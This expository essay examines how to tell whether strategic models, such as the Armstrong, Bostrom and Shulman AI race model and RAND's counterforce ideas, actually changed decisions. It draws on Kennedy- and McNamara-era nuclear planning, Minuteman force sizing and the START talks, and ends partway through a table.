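# How to tell whether strategic models influenced decision-makers

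## What it means for a strategic model to influence a decision

A strategic model is a simplified account of how rivals' choices depend on each other, which people use to give advice or make predictions. It can be a set of equations or just a sentence or two, such as the claim that a state which can always retaliate has little reason to fear a surprise attack. Strategists have built models of nuclear deterrence and arms races since the early Cold War, and more recently of competition between the companies and states that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Officials and executives often talk in the terms of these models, but it is hard to tell whether the models changed what they did, because someone who decided on other grounds can still use a model afterwards to explain the decision.

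### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of an AI race, in which developers trade safety against speed because being first is valuable. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, first released the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

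Two other quantities affect the incentives. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking, and when µ is large, cutting corners gains a team little.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 1. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.5, its score (capability minus safety) would be 0.3, and the weaker team could beat it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. The weaker team would take that gamble, because it would have nearly a one-in-five chance of success and losing is worth zero to it. The stronger team therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3. The weaker team could then draw level only by abandoning all precautions,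 which would gain it nothing. In general, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example the chance of disaster is 70 percent, and halving the enmity would lower it to 40 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues averaged over all possible draws of capability and compared three states of knowledge. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

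| What each team knows | µ = 1, *e* = 1 | µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | µ = 2, *e* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No one's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 42% |

The 50 percent in the first row comes from balancing what a team gains and loses by reducing its safety slightly. If the team cuts safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster by the same amount in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. When µ and *e* are both 1, the gain equals the loss at *s* = ½.

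Less enmity and a larger µ both lower the risk. Adding teams usually raises it. With five teams in the conditions of the first column, the three figures become 80, 83 and 83 percent. The researchers were surprised by the effect of information. Their abstract states that danger grows the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, but the results in the body of the paper are more mixed. Teams that know nothing are always at least as safe as the others, but in the middle column teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only their own strength.

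A reader can also take two different lessons from the model. One is that a single team's best reply to a reckless rival is often to cut safety. The other is Armstrong and colleagues' recommendation that the teams build trust, merge projects and agree on common aims. An executive who says the company must hurry because a rival would otherwise get there first is giving a race rationale, which accepts the model's premise but drops its advice. Anyone who says that the model influenced the executive needs to specify which lesson the executive took from it.

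### Influence as a difference

A model influences a decision if, without the model, the decision, its timing or its content would have been different. This definition borrows from the philosopher David Lewis, who thought of a cause as "something that makes a difference" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, 2001). Rationalization is the use of a model to justify a decision reached on other grounds.

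Lewis later loosened the test to allow for chance, so that a cause is something without which the effect would have been much less likely. This version suits politics, where little is certain. A memorandum that raised the chance of a treaty from one in ten to one in two influenced the treaty, even though the treaty might have happened without it.

Backup causes are another problem for asking what would have happened otherwise. In the encyclopedia's example, two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second holds back on seeing the first pull the trigger. The first assassin killed the dictator, even though he would have died anyway. Strategic ideas often have backups too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a race model, builds on both *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, and work on the economics of patent races from 1979 to 1987. An official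 who never saw *Racing to the Precipice* could have picked up similar reasoning from the economists. Lewis handled such cases by tracing the chain of steps that actually led to the effect. It also helps to specify what we are imagining absent, since removing a single paper may change nothing even where removing the whole family of race models would change a good deal.

For a strategic model to affect what is done, five conditions must hold: the model was ready in time for the decision, it reached the decision-maker, the decision-maker understood and believed it, it changed the choice, and someone carried out that choice. Even if each condition had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold only about one time in six.

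Timing is the easiest link to check. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies its model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI. The accord was signed on September 29, 2026, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026). *Prizes* came out in November, so it cannot have shaped the signing, though it could still affect how officials apply the accord.

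It is harder to establish that a decision-maker understood the model. An official who had read only the abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* would believe that more information always means more danger, and might oppose a disclosure rule that, in the full model, reduces danger under some conditions. A simplified version of the model would then have influenced the official.

Most disputes are about the fourth link. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that race reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. A race model influenced such officials only if, without the model, they would have refused that risk or accepted it later or on other terms. The fifth link can fail even when all the others hold, as when a minister signs a directive and the armed forces ignore it.

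*Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) measured something close to this chain for social science research, using a survey that asked Canadian scholars what had become of their work over the previous five years. Of 1,229 scholars, 868 said that they had at least sometimes passed results to practitioners, 800 that practitioners had read and understood their work, 630 that practitioners had cited it, and 460 that their results had influenced a choice or decision. More than a quarter of the scholars whose work practitioners had cited did not report influence. These figures are the scholars' own estimates and probably run high.

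### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

Much of the vocabulary for these questions comes from Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar of evaluation who spent decades studying what officials do with research. The usual distinction has three parts. Instrumental use settles a specific choice. Conceptual use changes how people understand a problem. Symbolic use supports a position that someone already holds. (Weiss's own lists were longer. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) credits her with four types and says that other scholars added symbolic use as a fifth, whereas the William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) treats symbolic use as another name for her "tactical" type.)

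A race model could be used in all three ways. Two laboratories might merge because their directors had used it to work out how enmity between them affects risk. A minister might start to think of AI as a race with a finish line and ask advisers for different options. A company that had already set an early release date might cite the race to defend that date to its critics.

Instrumental use is influence by definition, because Landry and colleagues describe it as use that leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. Weiss thought it was rare. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of her 1979 article, lists the conditions she considered necessary. They include a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, an issue that depends at least partly on information, and clear findings that arrive while the decision is still open and do not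 conflict with strong political interests.

Weiss thought conceptual use, which she called "enlightenment", was much more common. It is slow, and according to *The political use of knowledge in the policy process* (Daviter, 2015), she thought decision-makers might take five or ten years or more to respond to consistent evidence. Conceptual use becomes influence only if the new way of thinking eventually changes a decision, which it may not do. In a talk recorded in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, Weiss remarked that enlightenment is sometimes mainly a matter of vocabulary.

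Symbolic use is the opposite of influence only in the simple case. Daviter quotes Whiteman's definition, which separates symbolic use from other uses by timing alone, since the information comes in after people have settled their position. Historians can look for that sequence in the archives. But Daviter objects that the definition leaves out too much, because officials also use expertise to contest who has the authority to decide. A minister whose mind the model did not change may still have used it to win over the finance ministry, and without it the programme might have died. In that case the model rationalized the minister's preference and also influenced the government's decision, so a claim of influence needs to specify whose decision it concerns.

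In practice the categories overlap. The National Research Council doubts that users themselves can distinguish them clearly when they explain how they used a piece of research, and no outsider can observe their reasoning directly.

### Shared words and missing traces

People often mistake shared words for influence. A president who speaks of an "arms race" may have learned the phrase from a strategist, a newspaper or a speechwriter. Behaviour that matches a model can mislead in the same way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race showed a stronger tendency to choose the unsafe option. Race models give reasons to expect this behaviour, but the incentives of the game can produce it in people who have never heard of the models. If a real laboratory cuts its safety testing when a competitor pulls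 ahead, the model may have described the situation correctly without influencing the decision.

A frequent source of this error is a common cause, a third factor that produces both the model and the decision and makes them look linked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* traces the first precise statement of the idea to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach in 1956. Suppose a rival state tests a more accurate missile. Within a year, a strategist publishes a model showing how vulnerable existing missile silos are, and the government orders stronger ones. The order follows the publication and even uses some of its phrases. Yet the air force had seen the same test and might have asked for stronger silos without the model. The right comparison is therefore with what the government would have done if the missile test had happened but the model had not existed.

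The opposite error is to overlook influence that left no trace. The William T. Grant Foundation gives the example of a school district that adopts a curriculum without knowing that research supports it. An official can also absorb a strategic idea from a colleague or a university course and never cite anyone. Weiss told Dale (2003), in *In Conversation*, that she wrote a three-volume evaluation of an American anti-poverty programme in the 1960s and heard nothing back from the government. That silence alone could not show whether anyone had used it.

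Delay also makes influence hard to detect. Weiss's talk at MIT described DARE, a programme in which police officers taught American schoolchildren to refuse drugs. Randomised evaluations showed that children who took part were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers. School districts kept the programme for years, partly because they valued the contact between pupils and police. About eight years after the first evaluations, many of the districts that Weiss's team studied were cutting it back or dropping it. A researcher who looked early would have found no influence. By the time districts changed course, teenage drug use no longer seemed the crisis it had been in the early 1980s, so a researcher would have had to separate the effect of the evaluations from the effect of that change.

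### Three views and the questions that divide them

Scholars disagree about how often strategic models have made a difference to decisions. Some argue that strategists changed what governments did. Others are more sceptical, and argue that the models mostly justified decisions that officials had already made for military, bureaucratic or political reasons. A third view is that the justification itself has consequences, because the vocabulary a government borrows to defend one choice constrains its later ones.

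Scholars disagree about what citations and shared wording can show, whether strategists who take office bring their models with them, and how far to trust what officials say about their own reasons, at the time or decades later. They also disagree about whether Moscow ever accepted Western deterrence theory during the Cold War. Another question is whether a decision would have been the same without the model. Scholars approach this question by asking how much more probable each piece of evidence is under one explanation than under its rival. They also ask whether behaviour moves closer to a model once people begin to use it. The disputes over AI are more recent, and are about whether developers who cite a race as their reason are acting on it, and whether models of such a race have changed government policy.

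## The view that strategists changed what governments did

Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) is the best-known statement of the view that strategists changed policy. Kaplan, an American journalist, wrote about a small group of men who, in the publisher's words, "devised the plans and shaped the policies" for using nuclear weapons. Many of them had worked in the 1950s at RAND, a research institute in California funded by the US Air Force, and several moved to the Pentagon after John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961. Tannenwald (2020), in *Reining in Nuclear War Planners*, remembers the book as required reading for students of security in the late 1980s. Kaplan claims that the strategists' ideas were powerful, but he does not claim that they were right. According to Li (2018), in *Realistically imagining the unimaginable*, he thought they relied too much on calculation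 when they had so little data about nuclear war.

The political scientist Michael Desch is more cautious. In *The Scientific Strategists Follow the Economists to an Intellectual Dead End*, he argues that social science sometimes affected nuclear strategy directly but more often did so indirectly, by shaping how presidents and senior officials thought about using nuclear weapons in a confrontation rather than by changing doctrine or operational plans. In Weiss's terms, Desch mostly claims conceptual use, while Kaplan also claims instrumental use. Kaplan's claim is easier to check, because the US government has declassified much of the record of how it revised its nuclear war plan in 1961 and 1962.

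Anyone checking this view can look at a government's declaratory policy, war plans and procurement. Declaratory policy is what the government says it would do with its forces, war plans are the orders those forces would carry out, and procurement is what it buys. These can differ, since a president can promise restraint while bomber crews still have orders to destroy cities, and today's weapons often reflect an earlier government's choices. A strategist who writes a minister's speech has changed declaratory policy but may not have changed war plans or procurement.

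### The plan that Kennedy inherited

The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) combined the nuclear strikes of the US armed services into one schedule. General Thomas Power directed the staff that wrote it and also led Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles. The first version, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961. According to *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007), it had 1,043 aiming points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. Its 16 options differed only in how much time the forces had to prepare, from an immediate launch of the weapons on alert to a launch of everything after 28 hours. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) takes its title from an American estimate that also put deaths in China at 104 million.

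Many insiders disliked this plan before any RAND recruit reached the Pentagon. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), a secret account by the command's own historians, records objections from President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, and from the Army, the Navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and the Pacific. They objected mainly that the plan was excessive, since planners had assigned several weapons to many targets and had counted damage from blast but not from fire or radiation. If these critics had prevailed on their own, the strike would most likely have been smaller.

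### Kaufmann's "no cities" briefing

William Kaufmann, a political scientist at RAND, wanted a plan that a president could carry out in parts. He had attacked the threat of "massive retaliation" in a 1954 essay. He argued that to deter an enemy, a country had to persuade it that the country could act, that the enemy would then lose more than it stood to gain, and that the country really would act. A threat to answer a small war with an all-out nuclear attack did not meet all three conditions.

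At RAND he turned to what the United States should do if a nuclear war began anyway. He presented his answer in a briefing on counterforce, which means aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear forces. The United States would strike Soviet bomber bases and missile sites, spare the cities, and hold back enough weapons to destroy those cities later. Soviet leaders would then have a reason not to fire their remaining weapons at American cities, because they would lose their own in return. They would not have that reason if the first American strike had already destroyed Soviet cities.

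The argument holds only if the American reserve survives and Soviet leaders notice that their cities are intact. Those leaders must also remain alive and in control of their forces, so that someone can order them to hold fire.

In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor William Kaufmann* (1996), Kaufmann recalled that the usual estimates were about 100 million American deaths if the Soviet Union attacked cities, and about 10 million if it avoided them and the United States had some civil defence. On those figures, even a one-in-three chance of mutual restraint would save 30 million lives on average. Kaufmann admitted that the prospect of 10 million deaths was hardly comforting, and he doubted that it made the American threat much more credible, except as public relations.

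Counterforce and sparing cities were both existing ideas. Kistiakowsky had complained, among other things, that SIOP-62's targeting was already essentially counterforce. Richard Leghorn, a former Air Force officer, had published *No Need to Bomb Cities to Win War* in January 1955. RAND had no settled view, and in its *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, analysts were still asking whether to target cities or military forces and whether counterforce missions were feasible. Kaufmann worked out the bargaining logic and took it to people who could act on it.

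Part of the Air Force's leadership favoured the idea before Kennedy took office, but Power, the general in charge of the war plan, did not. According to Kaplan, the Air Force chief of staff, General Thomas White, repeatedly urged Power to hear the briefing. When Power heard it in December 1960, he interrupted within two minutes, demanded to know why anyone wanted to save Soviet lives, and eventually walked out. Speaking 35 years later, Kaufmann remembered Power as bitterly opposed but General Curtis LeMay, the vice chief of staff in 1960, as sympathetic.

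### From the draft guidance to SIOP-63

Kennedy's secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, ordered a review of the war plan in March 1961. On April 1 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, told Power's planners to study several improvements, including "additional flexibility". RAND's specific ideas reached the Chiefs in early May. Henry Rowen and Daniel Ellsberg, who had both come from RAND, had worked on a new statement of basic national security policy. Ellsberg wrote the draft on nuclear war and has published his own copy in *Basic National Security Policy (BNSP)*. McNamara's office sent the draft to the Chiefs with a list of questions about whether the military could hold back a reserve, avoid cities and government control centres, or spare whole countries.

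The request to spare government centres is the most revealing, because it follows from Kaufmann's logic. An officer who wants to win a war quickly has good reason to destroy the enemy's high command. Sparing it makes sense only if someone in Moscow must be able to call off the Soviet attack. According to Kaplan, Ellsberg gave this reason in his draft, warning that if the high command were destroyed, surviving Soviet units would still retaliate and nobody could restrain them.

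Lemnitzer, as chairman, replied for the Chiefs in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15*. They agreed on the need for more control and less unnecessary destruction, and said that the existing plan was more flexible than it looked. But they thought that a declared policy of controlled response and pauses for negotiation "would undermine the credibility of our deterrent and increase the risk of defeat". They argued that the forces needed a simple plan in the chaos after an attack, and that many Soviet military targets were too close to cities for the United States to hit the targets and spare the cities. They also pointed out that the policy could work only if the Soviet Union acquired the means to fight in the same way.

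Power, who directed the planning, saw no need for new guidance. Strategic Air Command's historians record that he told the Chiefs in February and again in June that the existing guidance would do for the next plan. In July he proposed to go ahead with it if nothing new arrived by August 1. This is unusually direct evidence that, without pressure from McNamara's office, he would have reused the old guidance.

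The Chiefs' new guidance, which arrived on October 30, 1961, divided the targets into three tasks. Task I covered nuclear forces, Task II covered other military targets outside major cities, and Task III covered military, industrial and government targets in those cities. The guidance set out five attack options. In the first four, the United States would carry out Task I alone or Tasks I and II together, either pre-emptively, on clear intelligence that an attack was coming, or after detecting an attack under way. In the fifth, it would carry out all three tasks after detecting an attack.

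| What McNamara's office asked about | SIOP-62 | SIOP-63 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparing cities | No | Yes, in four of the five options |
| Sparing government centres | No | Yes, in the same four options; Task I also exempted national military command centres |
| Sparing particular countries | Partly, though the guidance had not mentioned it | Yes, for China and the Soviet satellites, in every option |
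| Holding back a reserve | No, the plan was to launch every available weapon | Partly, with some aircraft but no missiles |

Kennedy already wanted more choice. In his 1962 State of the Union address, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* quotes, he rejected "any all-or-nothing posture". But that left open which options he wanted, and he might have settled for a smaller strike or more power to recall bombers. The RAND recruits turned his general wish into a specific strategy, in which cities would be attacked last and the threat to them would serve as a bargaining tool.

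Others were also looking for alternatives. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a staff summary, describes how Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working at the White House, criticised SIOP-62 during the Berlin crisis and proposed a small surprise attack on the Soviet Union's intercontinental forces. Fear of war over Berlin may therefore have been a common cause, since it gave officials a reason to want limited options whatever RAND had written. It cannot explain the draft guidance of early May, which came before the crisis reached its height that summer. Kaysen's paper also doesn't show that the White House would have reached the same ideas alone, because McNamara's staff had already been promoting them for months.

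### Speeches and weapons

Influence on declaratory policy is the easiest to show. Kaufmann wrote speeches for McNamara, who described the new strategy to NATO ministers in a secret speech in Athens in May 1962 and then publicly at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor in June. In the Ann Arbor address, known as *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (1962), he argued that the main aim in a nuclear war should be "destruction of the enemy's military forces, not of his civilian population". He added that the alliance could keep enough striking power in reserve even after a massive surprise attack. These are the two parts of Kaufmann's argument, and a general wish for flexibility would not have produced them.

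The speech caused a furor, and McNamara soon played down the idea. He later turned to assured destruction, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage even after absorbing a first strike. But the war plan, SIOP-63, took effect on August 1, 1962, and according to Burr it shaped American planning until the mid-1970s. A historian who studied only the speeches would conclude that the RAND ideas had mattered for a year or two.

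The evidence on procurement is weaker. According to the Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, McNamara decided in early 1962 to calculate the size of the force from its targets. His staff would list the aiming points, calculate how many weapons of what yield had to reach them, and add a margin for losses in a Soviet first strike. This resembles the systems analysis RAND had developed, so the strategists may well have changed how the Pentagon decided what to buy. But the same method works when the targets are cities, so its use does not show that the "no cities" idea changed what the Pentagon bought.

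The forces of 1962 did not suit the new strategy. SIOP-63 had 1,712 aircraft but only 247 ballistic missiles, and the planners needed all the missiles for early strikes on Soviet nuclear forces. That left none for the protected reserve that Kaufmann's reasoning depended on.

### A massive strike all the same

The main objection to Kaplan's view is that the new plan would have been about as destructive as the old one. Kaysen's critique of SIOP-62, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum for General Parker* (1961), put the full force at about 3,400 weapons, and SIOP-63 had 3,419. Planners still needed a 90 percent expectation of severe damage to most nuclear sites, which according to Burr meant assigning several weapons to each aiming point. They also had to reserve enough weapons for Task III to cause significant damage to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese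 cities. Fallout still exceeded the Chiefs' limits in some friendly and neutral areas.

The restrained options also had low priority. When options competed for forces, planners had to favour the fifth, which included the cities. The option to hit only nuclear forces after detecting a Soviet attack came last. It was the closest to Kaufmann's reply to such an attack, and Lemnitzer doubted that anyone would ever use it. Strategic Air Command's historians added that the communications needed for a selective strike would probably fail in a nuclear war.

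Sceptics also point out that the Air Force had its own reasons to like counterforce. Destroying every enemy bomber base and missile site requires a large, accurate force that must grow each time the enemy builds another missile, whereas the Navy's new Polaris submarines could carry the modest number of missiles needed to threaten cities. On this view, the Air Force promoted Kaufmann because he gave it an argument for a bigger budget.

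That motive may explain White's enthusiasm and SIOP-63's long list of military targets, but it doesn't explain why the plan allowed for sparing cities. SIOP-62 had shown that the Air Force could justify such a list without sparing them, and Power opposed restraint. The new plan's size also suggests RAND's influence. The Army and Navy had mostly asked for less destruction, while McNamara's RAND advisers had asked for a strike that a president could divide. SIOP-63 could be divided but was no smaller than SIOP-62. This evidence is imperfect, because the Atlantic command had also asked for a reserve. But the exemption for national command centres is hard to explain without the bargaining argument.

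Kaplan's supporters therefore have a good case that the strategists changed the content of the war plan, although the Chiefs wrote the final guidance and Power's staff turned it into orders. It is much less clear that the strategists changed what would have happened in a war. Kennedy received a briefing on SIOP-63 on September 14, 1962, a month before the Cuban missile crisis. Burr recounts that the plan still did not give Kennedy and McNamara the flexibility they thought they needed, and that McNamara later explained that in a crisis he would have cut back the strike options himself. Richard Nixon was the first president to ask the Pentagon directly for limited nuclear options, but his successors did not get them until the late 1970s and early 1980s.

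## The view that models justified decisions already made

The historian Bruce Kuklick makes the sceptical case in *Blind Oracles* (2006), which follows American foreign policy thinkers from 1945 to the years after the Vietnam War. According to a review in *Origins*, he argues that the Air Force of the 1950s generally ignored its analysts at RAND unless their work supported a request for more money. President Eisenhower disliked abstract theory and gave the analysts little attention. Kuklick concludes that defence intellectuals brought knowledge to policy that was "no greater than the knowledge that decision makers in earlier times had".

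However, part of the book is about harmful influence rather than rationalization. Kuklick thinks Kennedy's advisers misread the Cuban missile crisis as a success for gradual escalation and then used the same formula in Vietnam. Shapley's biography of McNamara, *Promise and Power*, similarly connects theories of nuclear bargaining to the bombing of North Vietnam. If Kuklick and Shapley are right, the strategists' ideas did change U.S. policy for the worse. The charge of rationalization fits the 1950s better, and also the years after Vietnam, when former officials used theories about deep structural causes to explain why the failure was not their fault.

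In a dissertation on RAND's early research, Szalai (2015) argues that RAND's ideas lasted more because they could make many different policies sound scientific and rational than because they matched reality.

Some insiders were much more confident that analysts had influence. Hoag (1968), in *Defense Economics in Action in America*, wrote that economists and other defence intellectuals had significantly influenced military policy, and that new Pentagon procedures had consolidated their power. Analysis also seemed likely to matter most in defence, because so many defence questions involve numbers. DeLeon (1985), in *The influence of analysis on U.S. defense policy*, tested this belief by re-examining several defence decisions that analysts had apparently shaped, and concluded that prior analysis had influenced them much less than people had thought. Hoag could still be partly right, because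 analysts' methods can change how officials compare their options even when a study doesn't settle the decision.

### A thousand Minuteman missiles

From the mid-1960s, the United States planned to keep 1,000 Minuteman missiles, intercontinental ballistic missiles that the Air Force kept in underground silos. McNamara's Pentagon justified the force by assured destruction, the standard he turned to after playing down the "no cities" idea. Sceptics argue that this justification came after the number had been chosen.

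In an early plan, set out in his September 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara proposed 900 Minuteman missiles in silos by mid-1967 and another 100 on mobile launchers. The Air Force wanted 2,300 in silos and 300 on mobile launchers. McNamara justified his plan by counterforce, the ability to attack Soviet military forces, backed by a protected reserve that could destroy Soviet cities. He explicitly rejected "minimum deterrence", a force that could destroy the cities but could not attack the Soviet military.

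He also argued that the services' larger programme, which included more bombers and submarine missiles, would cost about $10 billion more over five years and destroy few extra targets. His estimates supported this for cities but less well for military targets. Under middling assumptions for 1967, either force would destroy 79 percent of the floor space in the largest Soviet cities. But the larger force would destroy 25 percent of hardened missile sites, compared with 7 percent for his, and 97 percent of unprotected ICBM sites, compared with 82 percent. If he had based the size of the force on counterforce, these figures would have been a reason to buy more.

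Ball (1980) attributes the build-up in *Politics and Force Levels* to bureaucratic bargaining, political pressure and the limits of intelligence, and criticises the official justification. Kennedy had inherited missile programmes from Eisenhower and had campaigned on a "missile gap", the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead. Soon after taking office, he doubled Minuteman production capacity. By September 1961 McNamara was telling him that the Soviet Union had only 25 to 50 working ICBM launchers, but the administration kept building missiles as a hedge against a later Soviet expansion.

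The official reasons changed more than the force did. In a 1963 comment on McNamara's latest plan, which the State Department's Office of the Historian later published, an official compared three years of proposals:

| Plan | Main justification | US ballistic missiles planned | Expected high-urgency Soviet targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1961, for 1967 | Counterforce | 1,987 | 1,225 |
| 1962, for 1968 | Limiting damage to the United States | 2,163 | 848 |
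| 1963, for 1969 | Assured destruction | 1,972 | 750 |

The missile totals include those on submarines. The official suspected that McNamara's figures were "the minimum the Services will accept", and thought the same arguments could justify 950 Minutemen as easily as the 1,200 McNamara now wanted. He expected Alain Enthoven, a former RAND analyst on McNamara's staff, to respond by changing "the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures". But he did not press for a cut, because the immediate saving was small and he did not want to give supporters of Barry Goldwater, a hawkish Republican senator, something to attack.

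By November 1963 McNamara had put numbers on assured destruction. After a Soviet first strike, American forces should be able to kill 30 percent of the Soviet population, about 68 million people, and destroy half of Soviet industry. (He also wanted them to destroy the government and its military controls.) Kermit Gordon, the budget director, pointed out what followed from this. Gordon (1963), in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, attached McNamara's own estimates for 1969:

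| Minutemen | Expected conditions: people killed | Expected conditions: industry destroyed | Pessimistic conditions: people killed | Pessimistic conditions: industry destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 17% | 30% |
| 950 | 69% | 82% | 29% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 87% | 30% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 89% | 32% | 53% |
| 1,400 | 72% | 90% | 33% | 54% |

Under expected conditions, bombers and other missiles would pass the test without any Minuteman missiles. The case for a large Minuteman force therefore rested on the pessimistic estimates, which assumed that about six things would go wrong together. The official who had reviewed the August version of the plan calculated that even if each of the six had a 50 percent chance of happening, the chance of all six happening was only 1 in 64.

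Gordon proposed deploying the Minuteman more slowly, without lowering the 1,200 goal, which would save $571 million in the 1965 budget. The objections he expected included uncertainty about Soviet forces and two political concerns: McNamara's figure was already well below the Air Force's request and the other Chiefs had agreed to it, and Congress and the public might not accept a budget with no further build-up.

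In the August estimates, 1,200 Minutemen under pessimistic conditions would kill 30 percent of the population and destroy 51 percent of industry, almost exactly the standard in McNamara's November memorandum. He may have chosen a standard that his planned force already met, although the match alone cannot prove it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Enthoven and a colleague later acknowledged that the required level of damage had been a matter of judgment.

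But the sceptics' chronology is only partly right. Bargaining in 1961 produced a force of roughly 1,000 missiles, but the planned number then rose to 1,300 before falling to 1,200 in 1963. In November 1965, McNamara called 1,000 the "previously approved level" in *Recommended FY67-71 SRF*, so the final reduction from 1,200 came after he had adopted assured destruction. That criterion may have helped to remove the last 200 missiles, because 1,000 is the smallest force listed in the November 1963 estimates that meets it under pessimistic conditions.

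### Assured destruction as a reason to refuse

One reply to the sceptics is that assured destruction influenced decisions after 1963 by helping McNamara refuse further requests. Shapley describes the services using counterforce to justify more missiles just when McNamara wanted the build-up to stop. An arms race increases the number of missile silos to target, but not the number of cities. In the table above, raising the force from 1,200 to 1,400 adds only one percentage point to each figure.

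Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that assured destruction never changed the war plan but became a rallying point for people who wanted to limit strategic forces. In the 1965 memorandum, McNamara kept the Minuteman force at 1,000 and refused an Air Force request for a new interceptor aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's official history for 1965 to 1968 says the Chiefs wanted to preserve nuclear superiority and often lost to McNamara.

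The assured destruction criterion cannot explain why McNamara first resisted the services, because he had turned down most of the Air Force's Minuteman request in 1961, while he was still defending counterforce. At most, it gave him a stronger argument for a limit he already wanted. The limit applied only to missiles, not to warheads. In his plan for 1968 to 1972, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he again held the force at 1,000 missiles but proposed to put several independently aimed warheads on each of 400 Minutemen.

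Another reply is that McNamara changed his justification because he had learned something. By August 1963 his staff had calculated that even 1,950 Minutemen and $80 billion worth of defences could not keep American deaths in a nuclear war below about 30 million. The Air Force analyst Glenn Kent was studying how far the United States could limit such damage, and in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, he credits that study with moving policy towards a secure second strike. Such findings are a good reason to stop promising to limit damage, but they don't explain why the planned force stayed so large once McNamara had a less demanding goal.

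### "Strategic stability" in the START talks

The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1982 and produced the START I treaty in 1991. Both governments said they wanted strategic stability, a condition in which neither side gains enough from striking first or building more weapons to be tempted to do either. In *Negotiating Primacy*, Cameron (2025) uses the archives to argue that the phrase hid a contest for advantage.

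Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin had given the idea its best-known form in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). If whichever side fires first can destroy most of the other's missiles, each side has a reason to fire first in a crisis. Each also knows that the other has the same reason, which makes waiting even more dangerous. The two sides could end up in a war that neither wanted. Schelling and Halperin proposed making sure that both sides could absorb an attack and still retaliate.

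Arms control should therefore protect weapons that are hard to find or destroy, and restrict weapons that are good at destroying the other side's missiles. Missiles with several warheads are a particular problem because, if destroying a silo takes two warheads, 20 missiles with ten warheads each could destroy 100 missiles in silos. Missile defences are dangerous too, because a defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike.

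If applied evenly, this reasoning would have restricted both countries. In 1980, by American estimates, the Soviet Union had 75 percent of its strategic warheads on land-based ICBMs, mostly in fixed silos. The United States had 24 percent on ICBMs and half on submarines. It was also developing more accurate submarine missiles, cruise missiles and stealth bombers, which could threaten the Soviet silos.

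President Reagan did not mention stability when he proposed the talks in November 1981. His administration began using the word in the spring of 1982, when a popular movement for a nuclear freeze was threatening support for new American weapons. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, told Reagan that he needed a dramatic proposal to "put you on the side of the Angels". In May Reagan called for deep cuts in "the most destabilizing nuclear systems", above all large ICBMs, which were mainly a Soviet strength. Officials described America's new missiles as stabilizing because they were harder to destroy, and said little about how well they could destroy Soviet ones. Reagan also presented space-based missile defence as a way to achieve more lasting stability, although Schelling and other arms control theorists thought such defences made a first strike more tempting.

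Cameron compares the two sides' positions in 1985 with the treaty:

| Issue | United States, 1985 | Soviet Union, 1985 | START I, 1991 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
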